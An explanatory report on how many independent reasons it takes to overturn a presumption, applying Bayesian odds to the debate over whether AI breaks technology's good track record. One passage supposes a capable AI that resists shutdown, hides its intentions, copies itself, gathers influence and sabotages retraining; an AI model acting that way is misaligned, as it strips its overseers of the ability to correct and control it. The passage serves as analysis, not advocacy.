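# General presumptions and claimed exceptions: how many reasons it takes to show that a case is different, with AI and technology optimism as the example

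## The question: a good general rule and a case said to be different

A presumption is a general claim that people assume holds for a new case until they have enough reason to think otherwise. A doctor who sees a patient with a sore throat presumes a virus, since most sore throats are viral, and looks further only if something about the patient suggests another cause. An exception is a case within the general class for which the claim is false, such as a sore throat that turns out to be bacterial. Nearly everyone who relies on presumptions accepts that exceptions exist, but it is hard to tell whether a particular case is one, especially when the general claim has a long track record and the suspected exception is unprecedented.

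Artificial intelligence is one such case. Many people presume that a new technology will do more good than harm (the technology presumption), but some of them think that AI will be different.

### The 2023 exchange

In September 2023, two people who think well of most technology argued the point in public. In *The "technology" bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holly Elmore (2023) said that "technology" is too mixed a category to predict anything about AI. Elmore founded PauseAI US. She explains in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore* that the group campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI until there is representative oversight of it.

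Elmore takes the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon. It means mistakenly thinking of several separate things as one. In Salamon's example, a little girl believes that being a writer means spelling correctly, so she tearfully denies that she has misspelled a word. Elmore thinks technology optimists do something similar. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor for diabetics are all technology. They tend to extend what people can do, but she finds little else in common among them that would help anyone predict whether the next technology will be good.

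She concedes that technical progress as a whole has done more good than harm so far. But enthusiasts who list the technologies that doubters got wrong tend to leave out nuclear bombs and chemical weapons. She also thinks that "weapon" or "alien mind" describes AI about as accurately as "technology" does, and each of these categories has its own precedents. She would still use precedents for narrow questions, such as predicting what a new machine-learning model will be able to do from what other models can do. To people who tell her that the world has never ended before, she answers that it has ended for most species, and that nobody would be left to record the destruction of a planet.

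Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, replied under Elmore's post the same day. He agreed with most of it and called it absurd to insist that every technology is good. But he defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that sufficient evidence can override, and compared it with "lying is bad". He thought that rule was usually right, though not for every lie, and most helpful when he could not see all the consequences of an action. When he suspected that a particular lie might do good, he used the rule as a reminder that he needed strong evidence first. He didn't think this made him guilty of a "dishonesty" bucket error.

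The comparison holds up to a point. Lies do their damage in much the same way, by getting people to act on false beliefs and by wearing down trust, so people can learn about the next lie from past ones. It is less obvious what hair clips and nerve gas share. Barnett only hinted at an answer in 2023, when he asked why anyone would expect catastrophe from AI "under standard incentives for businesses". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu gave a fuller answer in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argued that developers build successive versions of a technology, test them in the real world and fix what goes wrong, and that cars, planes and electricity all became much safer this way. If this is why technologies tend to turn out well, the presumption rests on more than a tally of past successes, and a person who claims an exception has to show that this process of trial and repair will break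 down in that case.

The rule against lying also differs from a rule in favour of technology in the biases it has to correct. A would-be liar usually stands to gain from the lie, so the rule protects him against his own excuses. With technology, people are biased in both directions. Barnett suspects that many people, plausibly most, are biased against whatever is new while they happily use what was new ten years ago, and he guesses that this bias affects their view of AI. He gave no data for this in the thread. People who build and sell a technology have the opposite bias, and a rule in favour of technology does nothing to check it.

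Elmore then asked why Barnett did not already see AI as an exception. Barnett answered that severe misalignment (AI systems with goals that their makers did not intend) did concern him, but that he had seen no good argument for expecting it by default, and that unless such risks are probable he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception to the general trend. Julian Hazell, another commenter, thought "probable" was the wrong threshold. He argued that someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of a very good future can agree that AI will probably be good, and still find 10 percent far too high for something so large and so hard to reverse. Barnett, who was objecting only to the label, accepted that the risk was much too high and said he strongly supports safety research and careful regulation.

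Part of this is confusion about words. One question is whether AI will do more good than harm, and a possible answer is "yes, with 90 percent probability." Whether to slow AI down is a different question, because it also depends on how bad a mistake would be in each direction. In the narrow sense of the word, AI is an exception only if it does more harm than good, and a person can think that unlikely and still want a pause. An exception also doesn't have to mean extinction. Nick Laing, who in the same thread put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent or more, expected most of the bad outcomes to be far less severe than extinction, such as a malicious actor controlling AI or inequality severe enough to cause unrest and war.

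### What the exchange left open

Barnett asked for "sufficient" evidence and for "strong" evidence, without saying how much that would be. Elmore thought there was already enough. Neither offered a way to measure it, which left open how many reasons, and of what strength, it takes to overturn a good presumption.

A less obvious question is whether the presumption should also limit the credence a person gives to each individual reason. Barnett came close to saying yes in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), which had moved from technical research on AI alignment mainly to policy and communications, had published a communications strategy aimed at shutting down AI development. Barnett commented that the track record of technological progress makes doom improbable to begin with, so people should be sceptical in general of purely theoretical arguments for it, especially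 vague ones that make no new testable predictions.

That comment treats two complaints as one. Vagueness is a fault in any argument, but the improbability of doom is a fact about the conclusion, and it is much less clear that it also counts against the argument. Suppose a friend reports seeing a cat in the garden one evening and a leopard the next, in the same light. Most people would rightly trust the second report less, because in most towns mistaken leopard sightings outnumber real ones. But someone who trusts the report less because leopards are rare, and then lowers their confidence in the conclusion again for the same reason, may be counting that rarity twice.

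### The terms

In his nineteenth-century *Elements of Rhetoric*, Richard Whately gave the classic definition of a presumption: it must stand until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) contrasts this definition with a newer rival. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in *Reasoning Practically*, describes Whately's condition as an "unless-and-until clause". In her example, Anglo-American courts treat a mother's husband as the father of her child unless and until something in the particular case indicates otherwise.

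She also separates rebutting a presumption from revising it. A blood test that rules out the husband as the father rebuts the presumption for one family and leaves it standing for the next. Revision means changing or dropping the general rule because it was ill founded or because circumstances have changed. Someone who calls AI an exception is trying to rebut the technology presumption and can still use it for vaccines and batteries. Elmore would stop using it for forecasts altogether, so a longer list of technologies that turned out well does not answer her objection.

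The other terms come from probability. Suppose a commuter's 8:15 train was cancelled on 5 of the last 100 weekdays. A base rate is how often something has happened in past cases of the same kind, so the base rate of cancellation is 5 in 100. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, which here is weekday mornings. If the commuter counted only mornings with heavy snow, the base rate might be 30 in 100. Her prior is the probability she gives to a cancellation before she considers anything specific about today, and 5 percent is a sensible prior on an ordinary morning. Odds express a probability as a ratio, dividing the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false, so 5 percent becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

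Then she finds the platform empty. Suppose this happens on 60 of every 100 mornings when the railway has cancelled the train, and on 6 of every 100 when it has not. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the case is an exception than if it is ordinary. Here it is 60 divided by 6, or 10. Multiplying her odds by 10 gives 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. She has good reason to check the notice board, but the train will probably still come.

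Odds also measure how far apart people's estimates are. In his 2024 comment, Barnett put the probability of human extinction from AI below 20 percent, and he believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent for this century if there is no global pause. These probabilities correspond to odds of less than 1 to 4 and more than 4 to 1, which differ by a factor of at least 16. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 would move a person from 20 percent to 80 percent, which is perhaps less evidence than the tone of the dispute would suggest is needed.

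Some evidence barely changes the odds because it fits both hypotheses. Barnett and colleagues imagine a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, either out of generosity or to poison everyone. If anything, a poisoner is more likely than the average colleague to bring food, but people eat the cookies because their prior for poisoners is tiny. Barnett and colleagues use this example to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI's friendly manner reveals little about its motives because its makers trained it to be friendly. The reply is incomplete, because the prior for coworkers comes from long experience of coworkers, and the two sides dispute which past cases, if any, could supply a prior for AI. Barnett and his co-authors also offer an argument based on evidence about AI itself, which is that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever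 catch one plotting to kill everyone.

A prior is only as reliable as the count it is based on. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records in 1662 to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody has such records for "P(doom)", AI researchers' nickname for the probability that AI ends humanity. The technology presumption lies somewhere between the two. There are many past technologies to count, but somebody has to decide what qualifies as a single technology, whether to include weapons, and how to weigh benefits against harms. Narrowing the reference class leaves cases that resemble AI more closely, but fewer of them, and the class of minds more intelligent than their makers has no past members.

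### Two opposite errors

One way to misuse a presumption is to treat every case as special. Every new technology has some feature that no earlier one had. If that were enough to suspend the presumption, it would never apply to new technologies, which are the only things anyone needs it for. Similarly, a man who finds extenuating circumstances for each of his lies never follows his rule against lying. Elmore runs this risk when she urges people to reason directly about how a more intelligent entity could harm them, and to stop worrying that people who raised superficially similar alarms in the past looked stupid to later generations. Those people were also reasoning directly, so how often they were right bears on how far to trust the method now.

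The opposite error is to hold a rule regardless of the evidence. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The techno optimists fallacy*, says he kept abandoning drafts about this error because he feared that nobody made it. Then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Yglesias concluded that some people do believe it is never a good idea to worry that a new technology is dangerous or needs limits. He thinks annoyance with Luddites, socialists and degrowth advocates has driven them to this extreme.

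Most people would reject a rule like that if someone stated it explicitly, but they can still end up following it through the way they classify cases. Nerve gas is a technology that did harm, but if we classify it only as a weapon, that harm no longer counts against technology's record. Elmore's complaint that weapons are put in a falsely separate category is strongest here, because a presumption will look well supported whatever happens if all its failures are moved elsewhere.

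Pessimists can do the same thing. Barnett and colleagues say that whenever new evidence seems to go against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the two reply that the theory was compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues grant that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come earlier. That request is fair, and a similar one applies to optimists. Anyone who says that sufficient evidence would override the technology presumption should be able to describe some of that evidence before it arrives.

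Several kinds of evidence help to avoid both errors. This report starts with probability theory, which is needed to work out how far a given number of reasons should shift a given prior, and whether the prior may also be used to discount the reasons. Probability theory does not settle who should carry the burden of proof or how serious a mistake would be, so the philosophy of presumptions and rules follows. Next come experiments and field studies of people who set a statistical rule aside because they thought their case was different, which suggest how often such people are right. With that background, the report turns to the record of past technologies and the warnings about them, which determines how strong the technology presumption is, and then to the particular reasons for thinking that AI breaks the pattern. It ends with forecasts of what AI would do, made in numbers by people with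 very different priors, some of which are beginning to be tested by events.

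## Probability theory: how many reasons overturn a presumption

The commuter on the empty platform had one clue, which raised the probability of a cancellation from 5 percent to about 34 percent. Suppose she then opens the live map on her phone and sees no train on the line. The map shows no train on 80 of every 100 mornings when the railway has cancelled the 8:15, and on 20 of every 100 when it has not, because the tracking sometimes fails. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds of 10 to 19 become 40 to 19, or about 68 percent. The two clues together make a cancellation more likely than not, which neither would have done alone.

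She can multiply the ratios only because faults in the tracking are unrelated to the reasons a platform might be empty. An empty ticket hall would have been a much weaker second clue, because whatever kept passengers off the platform would probably have kept them out of the hall too.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The multiplication comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that a case is an exception, given some evidence, equals the prior probability of an exception, times the probability of the evidence if the case is an exception, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. A matching equation gives the probability that the case is ordinary. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the overall probability of the evidence and leaves:

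odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Each further independent reason multiplies the odds again. If the prior odds are O and there are n reasons, each with likelihood ratio L, the final odds are O × Lⁿ. An exception becomes more likely than not once these odds exceed 1, so the number of reasons needed is the smallest n for which Lⁿ exceeds 1/O. For a prior probability of 1 percent, 1/O is 99. If each reason has a likelihood ratio of 3, five reasons are needed, because 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243.

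| Prior probability of an exception | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 reasons | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 percent | 18 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 35 | 20 | 13 | 6 |

(With a 10 percent prior, two reasons with a ratio of 3 bring the odds to exactly even, so it takes a third to pass them.)

None of these numbers is very large. Because the ratios multiply, an exception that starts out ten times less probable needs only one more reason with a ratio of 10, or three or four more with a ratio of 2. The strength of the reasons matters much more than it might seem from a list of them, since two with a ratio of 10 raise the odds nearly as much as seven with a ratio of 2.

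A feature has a ratio of 3, which is fairly modest, if 60 percent of exceptions have it and 20 percent of ordinary cases do. The worry that nobody can foresee all the uses of AI has a ratio close to 1, like the coworker's cookies, because it was probably just as true of electricity and the printing press as of the technologies that did great harm. Ratios for technologies are usually a matter of judgement, since nobody has a table of harmful and harmless technologies and their features.

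The table also includes only reasons for an exception. A reason for thinking the case ordinary has a ratio below 1, and a reason with a ratio of one third cancels a reason with a ratio of 3. If all the reasons are equally strong, five for an exception and three against it are equivalent to two for it.

The threshold that matters may also be lower than even odds. In the 2023 exchange, Julian Hazell thought a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI was already far too high. Raising a probability from 1 percent to 10 percent takes a combined ratio of only 11, and three reasons with a ratio of 3 each give 27.

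### Hume and Babbage on miracles

Long before anyone applied this calculation to technology, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Of Miracles* (1748) how much testimony it would take to establish that a miracle had happened. He started from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". In all our experience the dead stay dead, so the evidence against a resurrection is as strong as experience can supply. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. When someone tells him that he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume considers whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened, and rejects the greater miracle.

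Hume did this without numbers, but Peter Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, supplies some. Fred tests positive for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9 percent of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. The probability that Fred has the condition is only 1 in 1,002, though most people would conclude that he almost certainly has it. Among a billion people, the test would be positive for 999 of the thousand who have the condition and for 999,999 of those who don't. The odds form gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio of 999 is very strong evidence but the prior odds are 1 to 999,999.

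A second positive result would bring Fred to almost exactly even odds if the two tests' errors were independent. But if a harmless oddity in his blood had caused a false positive on the first test, it would cause another on the second, and he would learn almost nothing from the repeat.

Millican also shows where Hume's rule goes wrong. On 8 April 1967 a horse called Foinavon, at odds of 100 to 1, won the Grand National after a pile-up stopped the leading horses at the 23rd fence. Suppose that 5 percent of the BBC's racing reports contain a mistake. The chance beforehand of Foinavon winning in that way was far below 5 percent, so by Hume's rule listeners should not have believed the radio, but they were right to believe it. A mistaken announcer could have named any other horse and described the race in many other ways, so he was extremely unlikely to announce Foinavon and the pile-up by mistake.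 A listener has to compare the probability of the event with the probability of hearing this exact report if the event did not happen. Hume's rule works for Fred's test because the test could be wrong in only one way.

In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, a chapter of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), Charles Babbage accepted Hume's condition and tried to meet it. According to Courtney Taylor's *Charles Babbage and Mathematical Aspects of the Miraculous*, the Earl of Bridgewater had left £8,000 for works on the power, wisdom and goodness of God as shown in the creation, and the President of the Royal Society chose eight men to write them. One of the eight, William Whewell, wrote that mathematicians had no authority on such matters. Babbage, a mathematician who also designed calculating machines, replied with a ninth treatise.

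He imagined witnesses who are right 99 times out of 100 and are "absolutely unknown to and unconnected with each other". Out of 10,000 cases, two such witnesses will both be right in 9,801. The first alone will be wrong in 99, the second alone in another 99, and they will agree on a falsehood in one. Each additional witness makes a shared error a hundred times less likely, so the chance that six would all be wrong is one in a trillion.

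Babbage put the odds against a dead man's returning to life at 200,000,000,000 to 1. In Taylor's reconstruction, Babbage supposed that the world was 6,000 years old, with a new generation every 30 years and a billion people in each, which makes 200 billion deaths. He then used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability that something will happen next time as (s + 1)/(N + 2), where s is how often it has happened in N trials. With no resurrections in 200 billion deaths, this gives 1 in 200,000,000,002. Babbage observed that the odds against six witnesses agreeing in error are five times as great as the odds against the miracle, so six witnesses satisfy Hume's condition.

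In odds form, each of Babbage's witnesses has a likelihood ratio of 99. Five of them would raise the probability of the resurrection to only about 5 percent, a sixth to about 82 percent, and a seventh to 99.8 percent. Such abrupt jumps are typical when odds are multiplied. Someone who heard the witnesses one by one would see almost no change in the probability over the first four, and might reasonably wonder whether testimony was having any effect.

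Babbage went further and claimed, correctly, that some finite number of independent witnesses will always be enough, provided each is more likely to be right than wrong. Witnesses who were right only 51 percent of the time would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, and roughly 650 of them would make the resurrection more likely than not. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, similarly concludes, without the arithmetic, that enough merely probable arguments for the same conclusion should be able to outweigh any single argument that Hume would have called a proof.

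Babbage's argument depends almost entirely on whether the witnesses are independent, which he simply assumed. His prior matters much less. It treats deaths as draws from an urn and ignores everything that anyone knows about why bodies don't revive, but even if the resurrection were a million times less probable than he thought, he would need only three more witnesses.

### Reasons that fail together

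Real witnesses are seldom this independent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) gives the example of Paul's statement that 500 people saw the risen Jesus, which is one report about 500 witnesses rather than 500 separate reports. The four Gospels are not independent either, since the later writers drew on the earlier ones. Millican adds that the person weighing the testimony also needs to know that the witnesses are independent, and that when miracle stories circulate among believers, collusion or a common delusion will nearly always be the more likely explanation.

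In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that even honest witnesses who never influence one another may lack the independence that Babbage needs. In his thought experiment, as described by Philosophical Disquisitions, hundreds of sensible, sceptical people sit in sealed cells around a stage where a prophet has promised a miracle. Each writes down what he or she sees and leaves the report in the cell. Every report describes a man of about 150 pounds walking across a tank of water with nothing to support him.

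The witnesses have not colluded, but a good conjuring trick would fool them all at once. Suppose a reader of the reports initially put the probability of a miracle at one in a million, and of a trick good enough to fool everyone at one in a thousand. The reports rule out explanations on which some witnesses would have seen wires or a glass plank. But a miracle and a perfect trick would both produce unanimous reports, so the odds between the two stay at 1 to 1,000 however many reports she reads. She needs a different kind of evidence. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that people who helped to build the stage, or who watched from under the tank, might have noticed a trick that the audience could not see.

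Arguments that share a premise can fail together. Someone might argue that a highly capable AI would resist being switched off, hide its intentions, copy itself to other computers, gather money and influence, and sabotage attempts to retrain it. All five reasons for expecting AI to be an exception assume that the AI will have goals that conflict with those of its makers, so they all fail if that premise is false.

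Suppose each reason would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if the premise were true. Five independent reasons of that strength multiply to 243, enough to take a 1 percent prior to 71 percent. Now let c be the probability that the premise is true, and assume that people would put the reasons forward just as often if it were false, because they would find it just as convincing. Call the probability of hearing all five reasons in an exceptional case q. In an ordinary case there are two ways to hear them. If the premise is true, which has probability c, the chance of hearing all five is q/243. If the premise is false, which has probability 1 − c, the chance is q, because the reasons no longer distinguish an exception from an ordinary case. Dividing q by the average of these gives the joint likelihood ratio:

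joint ratio = 1 ÷ (c/243 + 1 − c)

With c at 50 percent, the joint ratio is 1.99. The five reasons seemed to have a joint ratio of 243, but together they are weaker evidence than a single reason with a ratio of 3. More reasons of the same kind hardly help, because they only shrink the term c/243, which is already tiny. The joint ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − c), where 1 − c is the probability that the premise is false.

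| Probability that the shared premise is true | Joint ratio of five reasons | Highest possible ratio, with any number of reasons | Probability of an exception after five reasons, from a 1 percent prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.99 | 2 | 2 percent |
| 80 percent | 4.9 | 5 | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 9.6 | 10 | 9 percent |
| 99 percent | 71 | 100 | 42 percent |
| certain | 243 | no limit | 71 percent |

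If someone initially gives an exception a 1 percent chance, no number of such reasons can make it more likely than not unless the chance that the premise is false is below about 1 percent. If they start at 10 percent, the chance that the premise is false must be below about 11 percent. A person who wants to persuade a sceptic should therefore usually defend the premise instead of adding more reasons. When the premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, a sixth reason raises the joint ratio from 1.992 to 1.997, whereas evidence that increases that chance to 90 percent raises the ratio to nearly 10.

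The result is sensitive to the harsh assumption that people would offer the reasons just as often if the premise were false. Suppose instead that a false premise would usually have been discovered, so that people would then be only a tenth as likely to offer all five reasons. With the premise still at 50 percent, the joint ratio rises from 2 to about 10.6. Part of the dispute about AI ought therefore to be over how easily a mistaken premise would survive. For example, if AI systems had no tendency to acquire goals that their makers didn't intend, people could disagree about whether researchers would have found that out by now or would still be making much the same arguments. The calculation also assumes that the premise is equally probable in exceptions and in ordinary cases. If it is more often true in exceptions, evidence for the premise is also evidence for an exception, and the limit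 is less strict.

Other reasons for worry don't depend on this premise. In the 2023 thread, Nick Laing feared that a malicious actor might control AI, or that inequality might become severe enough to cause war. Both could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners told it to. Adding these reasons therefore strengthens the case that AI is different more than adding a sixth thing that a hostile AI might do. They are still not fully independent of the other reasons, because all of the reasons assume that AI will become very powerful.

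Precedents on the optimistic side can share a premise as well. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's examples of cars, planes and electricity are evidence about AI only if its failures will also leave people able to notice and fix them. Anyone who doubts this premise will learn little even from many more examples of the same kind. A long record of success is strong evidence about the next case when the successes had varied causes, or when their common cause is clearly present in the next case too.

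### Reasons that someone went looking for

Independent reasons can still mislead if someone found them by searching. Every case has distinctive features, so a person who wants to show that a case is different can keep looking until they have enough reasons.

Suppose 100 features could make a technology look alarming, and each is present in 5 percent of ordinary technologies and 15 percent of harmful ones, independently of the others, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a critic picks five features before looking at a technology and finds that it has all five, their combined likelihood ratio is 3^5, or 243.

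Another critic goes through the 100 features and stops once he has found five that the technology has. His list looks the same. But 56 percent of ordinary technologies have at least five of these features, and almost all harmful ones do, so his finding five multiplies the odds that the technology is harmful by only about 1.8.

If he had gone through all 100 features and found only those five, the list would be evidence for the opposite conclusion. An ordinary technology has five such features on average, and a harmful one has fifteen. Finding exactly five is about 160 times more probable if the technology is ordinary than if it is harmful. The 95 alarming features that the technology lacks far outweigh the five it has, but a list of reasons for concern would not include them.

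A reader who sees only the list can't tell which of these searches produced it. She can ask how the author chose the reasons, and whether the author also reported the reassuring features. She can also try the same search on a technology whose outcome she already knows, such as the railway. If an hour's thought in 1830 would have produced five equally alarming facts about it, five alarming facts about AI shouldn't change her view much. If she can't find anything comparable, she should give the list more weight than her suspicion inclined her to.

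The same goes for reasons to think that a case is ordinary. AI resembles earlier technologies in many ways, and someone who wants reassurance can always find a few more. Holly Elmore is objecting to this kind of selection when she complains about enthusiasts who leave nuclear bombs off their lists of technologies.

Searching for reasons to make an exception weakens the case when each reason is weak and the case depends on how many there are. A reason that is decisive on its own is still decisive if someone went looking for it. For example, a blood test that rules out a husband as the father is just as conclusive when the person who ordered it hoped for that result.

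### The same old reasons used again

Dependence and selection both make people count too many reasons for an exception. People can also count too few, by using the presumption to dismiss each reason separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the general form of this mistake in *One Argument Against An Army*, on Read the Sequences.

In his example, meteors have been striking the cities of Freedonia, and its people suspect the neighbouring country of Sylvania. They have three pieces of evidence: the meteors fell near the Sylvanian border, the Sylvanian stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". Someone objects that Sylvania has trade worth billions with Freedonia. A believer in Sylvania's guilt recites the three pieces of evidence, counts three against one, and goes on believing. When someone else points out that Sylvania has no space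 programme, the believer recites the same three and again counts three against one. He can dismiss a hundred objections this way and end up more confident than when he started.

He has counted the same evidence a hundred times and each objection only once. Suppose he began at even odds, and each of his three pieces of evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3, which brought him to 27 to 1 in favour of Sylvania's guilt. If each objection has a ratio of one third, the first should bring him down to 9 to 1, the second to 3 to 1 and the third back to even odds. A fourth should leave him thinking that Sylvania is probably innocent. But if he multiplies by 27 again whenever he hears an objection, three objections take him to nearly 20,000 to 1 in favour of guilt. Yudkowsky advises that a new objection should always lower one's confidence somewhat, even when the balance of evidence still favours the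 old belief, because one's confidence already reflects all the old support.

A strong presumption makes this mistake very easy. Imagine a technology optimist who starts with a 1 percent probability that AI is an exception, then hears five independent reasons to think it is, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The first raises the probability to about 3 percent. He remembers how well vaccines, electricity and aeroplanes turned out, decides that 3 percent is nothing to worry about, and goes back to 1 percent. He does the same with each of the other four reasons, so he still believes 1 percent at the end. If he had started each update from the previous result, he would have reached 71 percent.

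He is right each time that no single reason comes close to outweighing the track record. But his starting point of 1 percent already reflects that record, so he can count it only once, and he has to add each new reason to the ones before it. A strong prior might also justify trusting the people who offer the reasons less, but that would need a separate argument.

Pessimists make the same mistake. Someone who has concluded that AI is an exception may hear that current systems mostly follow instructions, and answer with the reasons that first persuaded her. When she then hears that companies lose money if their products harm customers, she gives the same reasons again. Each fact may be too weak to change her mind on its own, and she may be right to still think AI is an exception after hearing both, but she should be less sure of it than before.

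## Probability theory: whether a strong prior should lower trust in the reasons themselves

A technology optimist who is told to add up the reasons for thinking that AI is an exception may object that they are poor reasons, partly because they lead to such an improbable conclusion. He may deny that he is dismissing them because of technology's track record. In 2024, Matthew Barnett responded to arguments for doom in roughly this way.

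Bayes' rule appears to rule out trusting the reasons less because of a strong prior, since the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. Fred's genetic test gives the wrong result for one person in a thousand whether the condition is rare or common. The condition's rarity should greatly affect what Fred concludes, but it should not lower his trust in the test.

Yet someone whose friend reports a leopard in the garden is right to trust the friend less afterwards. Laboratories have measured how often the test goes wrong, but nobody has measured how well the friend sees at dusk, so a surprising report is evidence about the friend's eyesight as well as about the leopard.

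### A source that may be unreliable

Suppose an analyst announces whether new technologies are exceptions. There is an 80 percent chance that she is reliable, in which case she is always right. If she is unreliable, she says "exception" half the time, whether or not the technology is one. A listener thinks a particular technology has a 1 percent chance of being an exception, and then hears her say that it is one.

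The listener can work out what to think by imagining 1,000 technologies, 10 of them exceptions, each with its own analyst of this kind. Reliable analysts assess 8 of the 10 exceptions and raise the alarm about all 8. Unreliable analysts assess the other 2 and raise the alarm about 1. They also assess 198 of the 990 ordinary technologies and raise false alarms about 99. Of the 108 alarms, 9 are true and 8 come from reliable analysts. The listener should therefore raise the probability of an exception from 1 percent to 9 in 108, or 8.3 percent, and lower his trust in the analyst from 80 percent to 8 in 108, or about 7 percent.

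The same announcement affects listeners differently if they start from other priors:

| Prior probability of an exception | Probability after the announcement | Trust in the analyst after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 44 percent |
| 1 percent | 8.3 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.8 percent |

The likelihood ratio is 9 in every row because analysts like this one say "exception" 90 percent of the time when a case is one and 10 percent when it is not. Neither figure depends on how common exceptions are. If r is the listener's trust before the announcement, the ratio is (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r). He can multiply his prior odds by 9 and get the right answer without working out how far his trust has fallen.

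He now gives the analyst only a 7.4 percent chance of being reliable, and the danger is that he puts 0.074 into the formula in place of 0.8. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 1.16, and he would put the chance that the case is an exception at 1.2 percent instead of 8.3. He would be counting the rarity of exceptions twice, once to lower his trust in the analyst and again when he weighs her claim against the same low prior.

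So Barnett was partly right. An optimist with a strong prior may reasonably think most arguments for doom are bad, even ones that would have impressed him on a neutral subject. But he derived that opinion from the 8.3 percent, so he can't use it to lower that figure.

He can use it when the analyst makes a claim about something else. If she calls a second, unrelated technology an exception, the correct ratio for that claim is 1.16, which raises a 1 percent prior to only 1.2 percent. The probability that the first technology is an exception also falls back from 8.3 percent to 1.2 percent, because an analyst who keeps finding exceptions is probably guessing.

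Trust can also recover. Suppose the listener looks up five yes-or-no questions that the analyst answered in the past and finds that she got all five right. An unreliable analyst would do this once in 32 attempts, so the odds that she is reliable rise from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1. Her announcement then raises a 1 percent prior to 72 percent. This calculation assumes that someone who was reliable about earlier questions is reliable about this one. People who distrust AI forecasters with good records in other fields usually question that assumption.

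### Estimates that are too good to take literally

A similar problem arises with estimates of how large something is. Some donors ranked charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar would do. They admitted that the calculations were unreliable, but saw no reason to adjust them because they thought they were as likely to be too low as too high. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate needs a large adjustment towards whatever one expected beforehand.

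He borrows an example from a website that ranks beers. BeerAdvocate treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. Three five-star reviews therefore brought a beer up to only 3.97, while a hundred brought it to 4.88.

For charities, he assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. The adjusted figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, in which each counts in proportion to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation s, the result is:

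adjusted estimate = x ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, to 1 if the standard deviation is 3, and to about 0.1 if it is 10.

This formula discounts an estimate according to its error, not its size. With an error of 3, it divides the estimate by ten, whether the estimate is 2 or 10. It discounts larger claims more heavily only if they also have larger errors, which Karnofsky thinks is true of "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm some enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Anyone who simply multiplies the harm by its probability seems forced to pay, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. Karnofsky supposes that a threat of size X also has an error of about X, since the stranger has made the number up. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (1 + X²), which is just under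 1/X, so a threat to harm a thousand people deserves less attention than a threat to harm ten.

People who pick the best of many estimates have a further reason to shrink it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option that looks best will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because it probably looks best partly through luck. If ten charities are all exactly average, and each estimate has a standard error of 3, the charity with the highest estimate will on average appear 4.6 better than it is.

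Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, one of the groups Karnofsky was criticising, replied in the comments. He agreed that estimates need shrinking, just as the best guess for someone who scores 150 on one IQ test is that they will score lower on another. But he denied that a normal distribution was right for cases like the mugging, or strictly right even for health charities, a few of which are extraordinarily cost-effective.

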